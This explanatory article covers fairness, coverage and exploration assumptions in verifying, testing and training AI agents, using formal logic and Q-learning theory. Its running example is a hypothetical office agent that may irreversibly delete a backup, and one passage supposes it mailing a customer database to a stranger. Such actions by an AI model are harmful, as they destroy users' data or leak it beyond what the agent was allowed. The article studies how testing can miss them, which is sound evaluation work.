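# Fairness and coverage assumptions in training and evaluating AI agents

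## What does it mean to assume that an agent will try every action?

To assume fairness is to assume that a system will eventually take any option that is available to it often enough. Computer scientists use fairness assumptions to reason about programs that run at the same time, mostly to exclude runs in which one program never gets a turn. Many results in learning theory depend on a similar assumption, that the learner keeps exploring, because a program that learns by trial and error finds out what an action is worth by taking it. Exploring means taking actions other than those that currently look best, in order to learn what they do. Software testers use the term coverage for how much of a stated set of actions, situations or sequences their tests have exercised. Training data can have coverage in the same sense.

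These literatures overlap in the study of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by using software tools. A developer who claims that such an agent has learned well, or that testing would have exposed a dangerous behavior, usually assumes at some point that the agent will try every action. That assumption can mean several quite different things.

Fairness in this sense is unrelated to the equal treatment of people, but reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) also uses the word for fair treatment. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues, 2016), for example, requires that a hiring algorithm never favour one group of applicants over another unless hiring from the favoured group has the higher long-term value.

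### An office agent with ten tools

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto set out the standard vocabulary in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning. The agent is the learner and decision maker, and the environment is everything outside it. At each step, the agent receives a representation of the environment's state and selects an action. The environment then produces a new state and a numerical reward, which the agent learns to maximise over time.

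The example throughout is an imaginary office agent, a language model with ten tools. It can search mail, send mail, read a file, write a file, share a file, look up the calendar, book a meeting, query the customer database, print a document and delete the backup. Deleting the backup cannot be undone. A person gives the agent a task, such as preparing the monthly sales report, and the run ends after at most 20 tool calls.

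*ProgAgent* (2026) divides the state of such a system into two parts. The first contains the databases, files and tools, and the second contains the history of the interaction, made up of the instructions, what the tools returned and the agent's reasoning so far. The agent sees only some of this state. For example, whether the backup is the last surviving copy of the accounts may not be in the text that the model reads. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the agent's policy as a rule that takes the history, rather than the full state, and returns a probability for each action.

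Suppose the office agent has just read a message that the disk is full. Its policy might give probability 0.70 to reading a file, 0.29 to sending mail, 0.01 to deleting the backup and zero to the other seven tools. The policy's support in that situation is the set of actions with a probability above zero, which here includes deletion. The support may change after a different message. A trajectory is the sequence of situations, actions and results in one whole run, from the first instruction to the last tool call.

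### Training and evaluation

Developers run agents for two purposes, and a gap in what the agent tries does different damage in each.

During training, the actions an agent tries affect how its behavior changes. Group Relative Policy Optimization, a widely used method, samples several outputs for the same prompt and compares each output's reward with the group's average, as Li and colleagues explain. Outputs that beat the average become more probable. If the office agent attempts the sales report eight times and never uses the deletion tool, none of the rewards reflects the effect of a deletion. The tool's probability may still change, because the probabilities must sum to one and a single network computes them all, but that change isn't based on the results of any deletion.

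During evaluation the policy stays fixed and only the evaluator learns. If the agent deletes nothing in eight test runs, the evaluator can't tell whether deletion is outside the policy's support, is merely rare, or happens only in a situation that the tests never set up, such as a full disk. If the policy would never delete anything in the situations that users will create, the evaluator has missed nothing that matters. But a learner that never tries an action may miss a great deal, because that action might have been the best one.

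A coverage claim does not automatically carry over between training and evaluation, even though the two often use the same simulated environments. Training runs come from a series of changing policies, and the finished agent may behave unlike any of the earlier ones.

### Possible, eventual, or by a deadline

Calling an action possible means only that some run contains it, so the agent can reach a situation in which the action has a probability above zero. This condition is easy to meet for agents that use a language model, because the model assigns a positive probability to every token (a fragment of text). Unless the developer cuts off unlikely tokens or removes a tool, every tool call that the model could write has a positive probability.

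A fairness assumption is the stronger assumption that the action will eventually occur. In the general form given in *Progress, Justness and Fairness in Modal μ-Calculus Formulae* (2024), an action that is possible sufficiently often will occur sufficiently often, and each formal version defines "sufficiently often" differently. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) includes requirements of both strengths for an agent that takes requests and delegates the work. One requirement is that the agent can always reach a state in which it replies to the user. Another is that every request eventually gets a response. An agent that could reply at any moment but never does meets the first requirement and fails the second.

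Giving an action a nonzero probability at every step does not guarantee that the agent will ever try it. Suppose the office agent grows more cautious as it learns, so that it calls the deletion tool with probability 1/4 at its first step, 1/9 at its second, 1/16 at its third, and so on. The probability that it never calls the tool is the product of 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on, which is exactly one half.

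If the probability of the call stays constant and positive, the agent will eventually make it with probability one, though perhaps not soon. If an agent deletes the backup with probability 1 in 100,000 at each step, whatever happened before, the chance of seeing a deletion is about 0.02 per cent in one 20-step run and about 18 per cent in 1,000 runs. A tester who wants a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one deletion needs roughly 15,000 full-length runs. A claim like this, with both a deadline and a probability, is the strongest kind and the only kind that a tester with a finite budget can use directly. It also requires the most information, because someone has to supply the 1 in 100,000 or at least a lower bound on it.

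### Who makes the choice

The office agent chooses which tool to call, but the environment determines what happens next, and the phrase "every action gets tried" doesn't distinguish between the two. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) gives the example of a command to turn off the lights that works 90 per cent of the time and otherwise changes nothing because of network delay or a system error. If an office agent calls the deletion tool and gets a timeout, it has in one sense tried the action, but no one has learned what a deletion does.

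The tester also chooses the task, the files on the disk, the available tools, and whether each run begins from a fresh copy of the office. Sutton and Barto describe an extreme use of this control in another chapter, *Monte Carlo Methods*. Under what they call exploring starts, each run begins with a randomly chosen state and action. Every such pair has a nonzero chance of being chosen, so over infinitely many runs each pair comes up infinitely often. They add that one can't rely on this in general, especially when the agent learns from the real world, where runs rarely begin this way.

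The boundary between agent and environment is partly a matter of convention. The rule in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment, however much the agent knows about it. By that rule, a manager who has to approve each deletion is part of the office agent's environment. Similarly, *Progress, Fairness and Justness in Process Algebra* (2015) assumes that a process with an available internal action will eventually act, but does not assume this when only external actions, which may need a partner, are available. The office agent's policy cannot make the manager answer, however often the agent asks for approval.

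The distinction determines who could make the assumption true. A developer can change the policy so that each tool keeps some minimum probability of being used, and a tester can schedule a test with a full disk. Neither can make a real network fail or a real manager approve a request, so an assumption about those events is a claim about the world and needs its own evidence. In a simulated office, the tester can also script the timeouts and approvals, but the results apply to the real office only as far as the script resembles it.

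### What counts as an action

In an exercise, Sutton and Barto ask what a driver's actions are. They could be movements of the pedals and steering wheel, the torque on the tyres, the twitches of the driver's muscles, or decisions about where to go. The actions of an agent built on a language model can also be defined at different levels. *Agent Lightning* (2025) treats everything the model writes in response to one call as a single action. *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also defines actions as larger than individual tokens and gives a tool call as its example. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) counts both text replies and tool calls as actions.

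How much the office agent has to try depends heavily on what counts as an action. If an action is a tool, there are ten, and the agent can try each of them twice in a single 20-step run. If an action is a tool together with its arguments, sharing one of 1,000 files with one of 100 colleagues already makes 100,000 actions, and sending mail adds far more because it takes free text. If the agent has to try every sequence of 20 tool calls, there are 10^20 of them even ignoring arguments, and trying them all at a million runs per second would take about three million years.

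Small lists have a different weakness because a coarse description can hide the action that matters. *Progress, Justness and Fairness* (van Glabbeek and Höfner, 2018) defines every fairness assumption relative to a chosen collection of sets of steps, each of which must get its turn. In one example, a program can either add one to a counter or reset it to zero. A run that adds one forever is unfair only if resetting has its own set. Likewise, if a designer groups "write a file" and "delete the backup" under "change storage", an agent that writes files every day and never deletes the backup has still given that set its turn.

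Somebody can also leave an action off the list because they judge it pointless. In their example of a can-collecting robot, Sutton and Barto explicitly leave out recharging when the battery is high, since it would be foolish then. This is sensible in a worked example, but a claim about testing needs to state such omissions, because "every action" covers only the actions on the list. Testers set such lists using test adequacy criteria, which are rules for deciding when a set of tests has exercised enough of the system.

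### Safety properties and liveness properties

Whether a fairness assumption helps depends on what one wants to show. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) models an execution of a program as an infinite sequence of states, in which a program that stops repeats its last state forever, and defines a property as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if all its executions are in the set.

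Informally, a safety property requires that something bad never happens. Formally, P is a safety property if every execution outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring into P. For example, "the agent never deletes the backup" is a safety property. A log that ends with the deletion is enough to show a violation, because nothing that happens later can undo the violation.

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Formally, P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has at least one continuation in P. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) gives the example that an AI agent should eventually respond to every high-priority request. A violation can't be proved from a finite log, because the agent could still answer a pending request after the log ends.

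Many requirements mix the two, and Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. In "The agent eventually files the report, and does not touch the backup before then," the first part is a liveness property and the second is a safety property. Adding a deadline can turn a liveness property into a safety property. "The agent files the report within 20 steps" is a safety property because no later step can undo a missed deadline. Liveness therefore hardly arises within one run of the office agent, but it does arise when the agent serves an unending stream of tasks.

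The assumption that an agent will eventually call each of its tools is a liveness property, so no amount of testing can refute it. Adding a deadline, such as the agent's first 1,000 runs, makes it a safety property, which the logs of those runs can settle. Fairness assumptions are useful mainly in proofs of liveness, and as van Glabbeek and Höfner stress, the resulting guarantee holds only if the system behaves fairly.

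"Safety property" is a much narrower term than "safe", and Allegrini and colleagues use safety in both senses. In their introduction, it means preventing an agent's actions from causing unintended or harmful consequences in the world, such as a trade that loses a great deal of money. In their formal requirements, it covers conditions such as never making an investment before another agent has calculated the risk. An agent can satisfy every formal condition that anyone thought to write down and still do harm that nobody listed. For example, the office agent could mail the customer database to a stranger without ever deleting the backup. Safety in the broad sense can also require things that no safety property expresses, such as eventually reporting a fault the agent has found. An agent that does nothing would satisfy "never deletes the backup" but would not meet this requirement.

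## What can a logical fairness assumption prove?

A fairness assumption divides the infinite runs of a system into fair and unfair ones. For the office agent, a run is everything it does while serving an endless stream of tasks. The value of a proof that relies on the assumption depends on which runs the assumption excludes and whether the real agent could produce one of them.

### Weak and strong fairness

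An option is available at a step if the agent could take it then. Weak fairness is the assumption that if an option is always available from some point on, the agent takes it infinitely often. Strong fairness is the assumption that if an option is available infinitely often, even if not continuously, the agent takes it infinitely often.

Temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states, expresses both conditions with two symbols. The square □ ("always") means at this step and every later one. The diamond ◇ ("eventually") means at this step or some later one. Combined, □◇ ("always eventually") means that something happens infinitely often, because however far the run has gone, it will happen again. ◇□ ("eventually always") means that from some step on, something stays true. The arrow → means "implies". In *Fairness*, a lecture on checking systems against temporal formulas,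 Katoen writes the conditions as follows.

- Weak fairness is ◇□ available → □◇ taken, or "if the option is eventually always available, then it is always eventually taken".
- Strong fairness is □◇ available → □◇ taken, or "if the option is always eventually available, then it is always eventually taken".
- Unconditional fairness is □◇ taken, or "the option is always eventually taken", whether or not it was available. Convergence proofs for Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error, place a condition of this form on every pair of state and action.

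Strong fairness implies weak fairness, because an option that is always available from some point on is also available infinitely often, but the converse is false. Suppose a script runs the office agent's ten tools in rotation, with deletion straight after writing a file, and skips any tool that is unavailable. The office software locks the backup for one step after each write while it copies the new file, so deletion is always unavailable when its turn comes. The agent uses the other nine tools forever and never deletes the backup, although it could have done so at eight steps out of every nine. This run is weakly fair, because deletion keeps becoming unavailable, but it is not strongly fair, because deletion is available infinitely often and never happens.

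van Glabbeek and Höfner describe the same trouble with a clerk who serves three windows in rotation. The customers at the third window arrive just after she has started at the first and leave just before she finishes at the second, so she never serves them. A queue would solve the problem. At each step the clerk serves whichever window has waited longest among those with a customer, and then moves that window to the back. But the queue has to remember an order, and van Glabbeek and Höfner cite a proof that any strongly fair method for n windows needs at least n! (n factorial) memory states, where a weakly fair one needs only n. For ten tools that is 3,628,800 states against ten. A computer can store that many in 22 bits, so a developer whose script picks the tools can have strong fairness almost for free.

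Neither condition requires the agent to take an option that is available only a few times. If the deletion tool is available only when the disk is full, and the disk fills up only twice during the run, the run is strongly fair even if the agent never deletes anything. A fairness assumption about the agent's choices does not guarantee that the situations offering those choices will occur.

### A ladder of assumptions

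Van Glabbeek and Höfner collected the notions of fairness in the literature and ordered them by strength, calling one assumption stronger than another if it rules out at least the same runs. The notions differ largely in what they count as an option. It can be an action, a transition (one particular step from one particular state to another), an instruction in the program, a set of instructions that act together, a component of the system, or a group of components. Each of the six has a weak and a strong version, which makes twelve assumptions. Two others are weaker than these twelve, and the strongest of all is one they call full fairness. The table lists the main assumptions from weakest to strongest, for an office in which the printer works independently of the agent.

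| Assumption | What it excludes | In the office |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | The whole system stops although it could take a step | Everything halts with tasks still in the queue |
| Justness | A step is possible, and none of the components it needs ever acts again | The printer has a job and paper but stays idle forever while the agent reads mail |
| Weak fairness | An option stays available and never happens again | Deletion is available at every step and the agent never calls it |
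| Strong fairness | An option keeps becoming available and never happens again | Deletion is available at eight steps in nine and the agent never calls it |
| Full fairness | No particular runs; any goal that always remains reachable counts as achieved | The agent can always still get to a deletion, so a deletion counts as certain |

What counts as one option matters as much as whether fairness is weak or strong. Fairness of actions treats every deletion of a backup as the same option, while fairness of transitions separates deleting a spare copy from deleting the last surviving one, because the two start from different states. Fairness of transitions therefore seems better for finding the dangerous case, but it works only if states recur. In van Glabbeek and Höfner's counter program, it guarantees the reset if the model has a single state for "the counter is positive". If the model has a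 separate state for each value, every opportunity to reset is a new transition that is available only once, so the run that counts upwards forever is fair.

It is easy to model a language model agent with its whole history in the state, because its policy depends on that history. But the history grows with every call, so no state occurs twice and every infinite run trivially satisfies fairness of transitions. Fairness of actions avoids this problem because all deletions have the same label, whatever came before them.

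No usable assumption can prove more than full fairness can. An agent that can reach a state where the goal is impossible can do so in finitely many steps, and no assumption about its later choices will then help. For example, once the backup is gone, the agent cannot restore a file from it. A goal is therefore provable only if it remains reachable from every state the system can get into. Van Glabbeek and Höfner prove that in a system with finitely many states, strong fairness of transitions is enough to guarantee every such goal.

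They also compare these assumptions with probability. Suppose every transition has a positive but unknown probability. A goal of reaching certain states then has probability one under every choice of those probabilities exactly when strong fairness of transitions guarantees it. This result explains why the increasingly cautious agent, whose probability of deletion shrinks at every step, may never delete the backup. A model of that agent needs a new state for every step, so strong fairness of transitions does not guarantee that it will delete the backup.

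### Is the assumption reasonable?

Van Glabbeek and Höfner conclude that fairness assumptions are justified in exceptional cases but that "by default they are unwarranted". In their main example, Bob keeps calling Alice, who at any moment can either answer or do something else, such as eat an apple. Using any notion of fairness in their survey, from weak fairness upwards, we can prove that Bob eventually gets through. But Alice may have broken up with Bob and may never answer. Assuming fairness amounts to believing that whoever tries often enough will succeed, and they find nothing in our understanding of the physical world to support that belief.

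van Glabbeek (2019), in *Justness*, makes the point again with Bart, who is trying to order a beer at a crowded bar that has no queue. At every moment the barman could serve him and could also serve someone else. Fairness promises Bart his beer, and van Glabbeek regards that as a false guarantee. Justness makes no such promise, because the barman whom Bart needs is busy with other customers. It does promise that a woman in Paris will eat her croissant whatever calls Alice makes in London, since nothing in London interferes with her breakfast. Van Glabbeek recommends justness as the default for this reason.

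The office agent is in Bob's position when it asks a manager to approve deleting a backup. A proof that the agent eventually finishes clearing the disk may assume that the manager will say yes if asked often enough. If she has decided to keep the backup, that assumption is false, and the proof, though valid, does not show that the agent will finish.

There is a good case for assuming fairness in other settings. The alternating bit protocol sends messages over an unreliable line by repeating each one until it is acknowledged. If the line may fail every time, no such protocol can be proved correct, and the analyst doesn't learn whether the acknowledgements and repeats work together properly. Van Glabbeek and Höfner accept the fairness assumption here because it rules out a permanently dead line, which lets the analyst check the protocol's design.

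Abstraction is another reason to assume fairness. *Progress, Justness and Fairness in Modal μ-Calculus Formulae* describes a model of a coffee machine with a loop at "brew", because a customer may order any number of cups. The loop also permits an order of infinitely many cups, so a model checker (a program that searches a model for violations) reports that the coffee may never be delivered. No customer places such an order. This infinite run exists because the modeller left out the number of cups, so a fairness assumption is a reasonable way to remove it.

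Judging from these examples, the good cases seem to be those in which something in the system makes the neglected option happen.

A script with a queue justifies a fairness assumption, and so does a sampler that gives every tool a fixed minimum probability. Nothing comparable constrains the manager. Van Glabbeek and Höfner point out that fairness can also be a requirement in the specification instead of an assumption, in which case whoever builds the scheduler has to ensure it.

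Katoen explains that a fairness assumption that is too strong can make proofs of correctness unreliable, while one that is too weak can make reported errors unreliable. An assumption that is too strong excludes runs that could really happen. Any error found in the remaining runs is still an error, but a proof of correctness may not hold for the excluded runs. If the assumption is too weak, a proof of correctness still holds, but a reported error may come from a run that could never happen.

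### State-action fairness and stochastic fairness

Fairness can also concern the results of an agent's actions. *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* (Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, 2020) compares two such assumptions that automated planning researchers had treated as interchangeable.

State-action fairness requires that if the agent takes action a in state s infinitely often in a single run, every possible result of a in s follows infinitely often in that run. Stochastic fairness is a condition on the process that produces the runs. Each possible result must have a positive probability, perhaps unknown, that depends only on the current state and action. Under this assumption, a plan succeeds if it reaches its goal with probability one.

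Their counterexample has three states in a row, l, m and r (for left, middle and right), and a single action. From l the action leads to m, and from r it also leads to m. From m it may lead to l or to r. Consider the run that repeats l, m, r, m forever:

l, m, r, m, l, m, r, m, l, …

It uses all four transitions (l to m, m to r, r to m, and m to l) infinitely often, so it is state-action fair. Yet it never goes l, m, l, because after each visit to l it passes through m to r.

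Suppose instead that a random process with the same transitions goes from m to l with probability 1/2. Each time it leaves l, it has an even chance of coming straight back, whatever happened before. The chance that it fails to come straight back ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024, and the chance that it fails forever is zero. The same argument works for any fixed positive probability. The goal "be in l, and be in l again two steps later" therefore has probability one under stochastic fairness, but state-action fairness does not guarantee it.

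The two assumptions agree on reachability goals, which require only that the system eventually enters one of a given set of states. Aminof and colleagues show this for policies that need only finite memory. Such a policy and its environment together form a finite random process, which eventually enters a group of states that it cannot leave, and then keeps visiting every state in the group. A state-action fair run does the same. If the run misses the target, the group contains no target state, and the random process has a positive chance of entering that group without reaching the target.

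Any goal that state-action fairness guarantees has probability one under stochastic fairness, because a random process produces a state-action fair run with probability one. The converse fails for goals about the order of events, as the example with l, m and r shows. Stochastic fairness produces every finite sequence of transitions that keeps having the chance to occur, but state-action fairness does so only for single transitions.

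This difference could hide a failure of the office agent. Suppose the agent deletes the backup to free space whenever two attempts to write a file time out in a row. A simulated file server that alternates between success and time-out is state-action fair because both results occur infinitely often, but it never triggers the deletion. A server that times out at random, with the same positive probability on each attempt, will eventually trigger it if the agent keeps writing files.

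The alternating server's run is no longer fair if the model's state also records the result of the last attempt. Writing a file just after a time-out then counts as a separate case with two possible results, and the server only ever produces one of them. Aminof and colleagues found that three published planning algorithms combined the environment with a device that tracks progress towards the goal and wrongly assumed that state-action fairness would carry over. As a result, the combined problem can have a solution when the original has none. The algorithms appear to be correct for stochastic fairness, which does carry over.

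### Why fairness is irrelevant to safety properties

All the goals so far have been things that should happen. For a safety property, such as "the agent never deletes the backup", a reasonable fairness assumption makes no difference.

A fairness assumption is reasonable here if it is realizable, meaning that every state the system can reach has at least one fair run starting from it. Whatever the agent has done so far, it can still complete a fair run. Katoen states the theorem that if a fairness assumption is realizable, a system satisfies a safety property under the assumption exactly when it satisfies the property without it.

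One half of the proof is immediate, because if every run has the property, then every fair run does too.

For the other half, suppose that some run, fair or not, violates the safety property.

1. By the definition of a safety property, the run has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. Logicians call it a bad prefix. Course slides from Saarland University put the same fact in terms of the whole system, which satisfies a safety property exactly when none of its finite traces is a bad prefix.
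2. The bad prefix ends in a state that the system can reach. Because the assumption is realizable, a fair run starts from that state.
3. Join the fair run to the end of the bad prefix. The result is a possible run of the system. It is also fair, because fairness depends only on what happens infinitely often or from some point on, and a finite beginning changes neither.
4. The joined run starts with the bad prefix, so it violates the safety property. A fair run therefore violates it too.

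If the office agent can delete the backup at its seventh call, then some fair run begins with the seven calls that end in that deletion. A fairness assumption therefore cannot rule out the deletion or help prove that the agent never deletes anything.

Without realizability the theorem fails. Suppose a verifier assumes that the backup exists infinitely often, □◇ "the backup exists", perhaps with a routine nightly copy in mind. In this office a deletion is permanent, so no run that contains one satisfies the assumption. The verifier would exclude every run with a deletion and wrongly conclude that the agent never deletes the backup. The ordinary weak and strong fairness assumptions avoid this problem for an agent with ten tools. Van Glabbeek and Höfner prove that these assumptions are realizable whenever each state offers at most countably many options (no more than one could number 1, 2, 3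 and so on). They build the fair run with a waiting list. At each step, they add every available option to the list, take the oldest entry that is currently available, and cross it off. Only finitely many entries are ahead of any given one, so every option that keeps becoming available is eventually taken.

### What a fair test campaign can promise

Fairness still matters to testers who look for violations of safety properties. They want to establish that a test campaign will eventually expose any violation the agent can reach. This claim is about the tester, the agent and the simulated office together. It is a liveness claim because it is about something eventually happening, so fairness can support it. Testers who check a program against a formal specification make a similar assumption about the program's hidden choices.

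Suppose the campaign is an endless series of runs, each with at most 20 tool calls and each starting from a fresh copy of the same office. Suppose also that every message and file has a maximum length. The combined system then has a finite, though enormous, number of states. The fresh copy restores whatever the agent destroyed, so every violation stays reachable. Each run also starts with an empty history, so states recur. Under these conditions, strong fairness of transitions guarantees that the campaign reaches any violation that is reachable from the fresh office. The tester still needs a monitor to detect the violation.

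The fairness assumption has to cover the combined system, including the agent's history. A simulated server can return each of its results infinitely often and still never produce the two consecutive time-outs that lead to the deletion. The guarantee also doesn't cover violations that cannot be reached from the fresh office. If the office's disk never fills up, the campaign will not expose a deletion that happens only when the disk is full.

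Even where the guarantee applies, it doesn't limit how many runs can pass before a reachable violation occurs. A fair campaign can contain a million clean runs, or any other finite number, before the agent deletes the backup. A tester who assumes only fairness therefore learns nothing from a million clean runs about whether a violation is reachable. Only an infinite campaign without a violation would show that none is reachable.

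### Why no log can settle the question

No one can refute a fairness assumption from an agent's logs, because the assumption is a liveness property. Even if the agent passed up a million logged chances to delete something, it could still delete something at every tenth opportunity from then on, and the whole run would be fair. In an office where deletion is irreversible, the agent would need a fresh backup to delete each time, as in a campaign with resets.

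A log cannot confirm fairness either. An agent that has deleted a backup at every tenth opportunity so far could stop today and use only its other tools forever, with deletion always available. That run would violate even weak fairness. Fairness depends only on behavior over an infinite run, and any finite log could be the start of either a fair run or an unfair one.

Evidence about fairness must come from a source other than the record of past behavior, such as the mechanism that selects the tools. A developer can inspect the selection script and prove that its queue gives each tool a turn, or inspect the sampler and prove that it keeps every tool's probability at or above a fixed minimum.

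### Finitary fairness

Ordinary fairness allows an option to wait for any finite time, and the waits may grow without limit. Alur and Henzinger argue in *Finitary Fairness* that real systems have less freedom than this. Under finitary weak fairness, each run must have some number k, possibly unknown, such that no option stays available for more than k consecutive steps without being taken. The strong version counts all the steps at which the option is available, consecutive or not.

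They illustrate the idea with two processes, l and r, that take turns on one processor. (These letters have nothing to do with the states in the planning example.) The schedule

l r l l r l l l r l l l l r …

is fair, because both processes run infinitely often. It is not finitarily fair, because the waits for r keep growing and exceed every k.

The argument for excluding such schedules is that a scheduler with finitely many memory states cannot produce them unless it can also produce unfair ones. Suppose a scheduler has k states and picks l more than k times in a row. It must have been in the same state twice while doing so. It could then repeat the steps between those two visits forever, picking l each time, and r would never run. So if all its schedules are fair, it can never pick one process more than k times in a row. A similar argument covers processes on separate machines, as long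 as their speeds stay within fixed limits, even if those limits are unknown.

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that under ordinary fairness, separate computers that exchange messages cannot be guaranteed to reach agreement if one of them may fail. Alur and Henzinger later showed that finitary fairness makes agreement possible, however many of the computers fail. But they also proved that a program with finitely many states satisfies a temporal-logic formula under finitary fairness exactly when it satisfies the formula under ordinary fairness, so the extra assumption adds nothing for such programs.

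While k is unknown, finitary fairness is still a liveness property, so no finite log can refute it. A log with a million steps and no deletion, for example, is compatible with k equal to two million, and the testing campaign still has no deadline. Fixing k turns the assumption into a safety property, which a log can refute. If k is 1,000, a log in which deletion was available for 1,001 consecutive steps and never happened shows that the assumption was false. If the assumption is true, k gives the campaign a deadline. But the tester has to get k from knowledge of the scheduler, because the logical assumption is only that some k exists.

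Finitary fairness is also a poor assumption for agents that choose at random. Alur and Henzinger note that a scheduler that picks between two processes by tossing a fair coin produces a fair schedule with probability one and a bounded schedule with probability zero, because an endless series of tosses contains runs of heads of every length. Likewise, if the office agent deletes a backup with probability 1/100 at every step, the chance of no deletion in a given stretch of 1,000 steps is about 1 in 23,000. An endless campaign will contain such stretches, and even deletion-free stretches of a million steps, so no bound k holds for the whole campaign. A tester who sets a deadline for an agent with a sampling policy therefore has to accept some chance that the deadline passes without the action.

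## Why do learning algorithms need every action to be tried?

A learner chooses between actions by comparing estimates of their value, and its estimate for an action it has never tried is only a guess. The classic proofs that trial-and-error learning succeeds therefore assume that the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often.

### The Q-learning update

A Q-learning agent keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each state s and action a. The number estimates the total reward that the agent will collect if it takes a in s and the best actions after that. Later rewards count for less, since the agent multiplies a reward k steps away by γ^k, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. When the agent takes a in s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it changes one entry of the table:

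new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, b)]

The maximum runs over all actions b in s′. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards the new estimate in the brackets. Suppose the office agent's entry for searching mail is 2, a search earns a reward of 1, and the best entry in the next state is 5. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the new estimate is 5.5, so the entry rises to 2.35 and every other entry stays the same.

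Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that with probability one the whole table converges to the correct values, written Q*, under four conditions.

- There are finitely many states and actions, and the probabilities of the next state and the average reward depend only on the current state and action.
- The rewards stay within fixed limits.
- The agent stores its estimates in a table, with a separate entry for each pair of state and action.
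- For each pair, the learning rates at its successive visits add up to infinity, but their squares add up to a finite number. The rates 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet both requirements.

Watkins and Dayan say the most important condition is that the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often. The condition on learning rates implies this, because each rate is below 1 and finitely many of them cannot add up to infinity. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent textbook treatment, lists infinite visits as a separate assumption. The visits can come from separate runs, so a trainer can reset the office as often as necessary.

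### Where the proof uses infinitely many visits

Watkins and Dayan build their proof around a card game. Each card records one step of the agent's experience: the state, the action, the reward, the next state and the learning rate. The newest card is on top, and the bottom card holds the initial guesses for the whole table.

To play action a in state s, the player discards cards from the top until one matches s and a. The player then tosses a coin that lands heads with probability equal to the learning rate on the card. On heads, the player collects the recorded reward, moves to the recorded next state and continues with the cards below. On tails, the player discards the card and looks for the next match. A player who reaches the bottom card receives the initial guess for s and a, and the game ends.

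Watkins and Dayan show that the agent's current table contains exactly the optimal values for this game. They then show that the game comes to resemble the real environment as the deck grows, so the table must approach Q*.

The second half of the argument uses infinite visits twice. First, the player must become unlikely to fall through to the old cards at the bottom. The chance of getting tails on every matching card is the product of the (1 − α) factors, which is at most e raised to minus the sum of the rates, and this bound goes to zero because the sum is infinite. Second, the recorded rewards and next states must average out to the true ones, which requires an unending supply of matching cards.

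Suppose the office agent deletes the backup on a full disk three times during training, with learning rates of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and never does so again. Each update multiplies the weight of the initial guess by one minus the learning rate, so the guess will always make up 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, or 1/4, of the entry for deletion. The rest comes from the three observations. Any error in the entry can spread to earlier states, because their entries depend on the best entry in the state that follows.

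Watkins and Dayan add that no method could be guaranteed to find an optimal policy under weaker conditions. Any finite sample can be misleading. For example, one action might give a reward of 10 once in every 100 tries on average and otherwise nothing, while another always gives 0.05. The first action's average reward is twice as high, but after 100 tries there is still a 37 per cent chance that it has never given a reward. More tries reduce that chance but never bring it to zero.

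Infinitely many visits are not always enough, however. In *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, Zhang (2025) verified the convergence of Q-learning with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. In this version, the learning rate depends on the time step and not on how often the agent has visited the pair, so one must separately prove that the rates at each pair's visits add up to infinity. Suppose the rate at step t is 1/(t + 1) and the agent deletes the backup only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. It deletes infinitely often, but the rates at those steps add up to only about 1.26, and the initial guess always keeps about 21 per cent of the weight in the estimate. Zhang notes that moderate assumptions about how the agent moves between states rule this out.

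### Cycle detection and fairness

In *On the convergence of cycle detection for navigational reinforcement learning*, Ameloot and Van den Bussche (2015) identify the condition of infinite visits as a fairness condition like those used in the theory of concurrent programs. They also use fairness, without probabilities, to prove that a much simpler learner converges.

The agent has to reach a goal where some action earns a reward. It stores one action for each state and remembers which states it has visited since its last reward. Normally it takes the stored action. If it returns to a state it has already visited, it has gone in a cycle, so it picks any action there and stores that one instead. After a reward, it forgets which states it has visited, keeps its stored actions and begins a new trial.

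The theorem covers tasks that Ameloot and Van den Bussche call reducible. In such a task, the states form layers around the goal, and each state outside the goal has an action whose possible results all lie in layers closer to the goal. On every reducible task, the stored actions eventually stop changing in any fair run. Fairness here means strong fairness of the agent and its environment together, so it covers both the agent's choice of action and the result, for each combination of current state, stored actions and visited states.

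An example with three states shows why they need this assumption. At the goal, every action earns the reward. The other two states offer actions a and b:

| State | Action a leads to | Action b leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Start | start or goal | middle |
| Middle | start or goal | goal |

The agent begins with action a stored for every state. In its first trial, a takes it from the start back to the start. It has found a cycle, so it switches to b, which leads to the middle, and from there a happens to lead to the goal. In its second trial, b takes it to the middle and a takes it back to the start. It switches from b to a at the start, and this time reaches the goal. The stored actions are now the same as at the beginning, so the two trials can alternate forever.

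This agent earns its reward in every trial and uses both actions at the start infinitely often, but it never tries b in the middle and its policy never settles. Fairness excludes this run because the agent returns from the middle to the start infinitely often but never chooses b right after returning. If it did, it would go back to the middle and have to make a new choice there.

### What the learner controls

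Ameloot later separated the assumptions by who could make them true. *On Avoidance Learning with Partial Observability* (Ameloot, 2016) lists five things that should happen infinitely often: each start state comes up, someone outside restarts the task, the agent picks each action it still allows itself, each possible result of a repeated action occurs, and a harmful action produces a warning signal. The agent can directly influence only its own choice of action, and a random number generator is enough to meet that condition.

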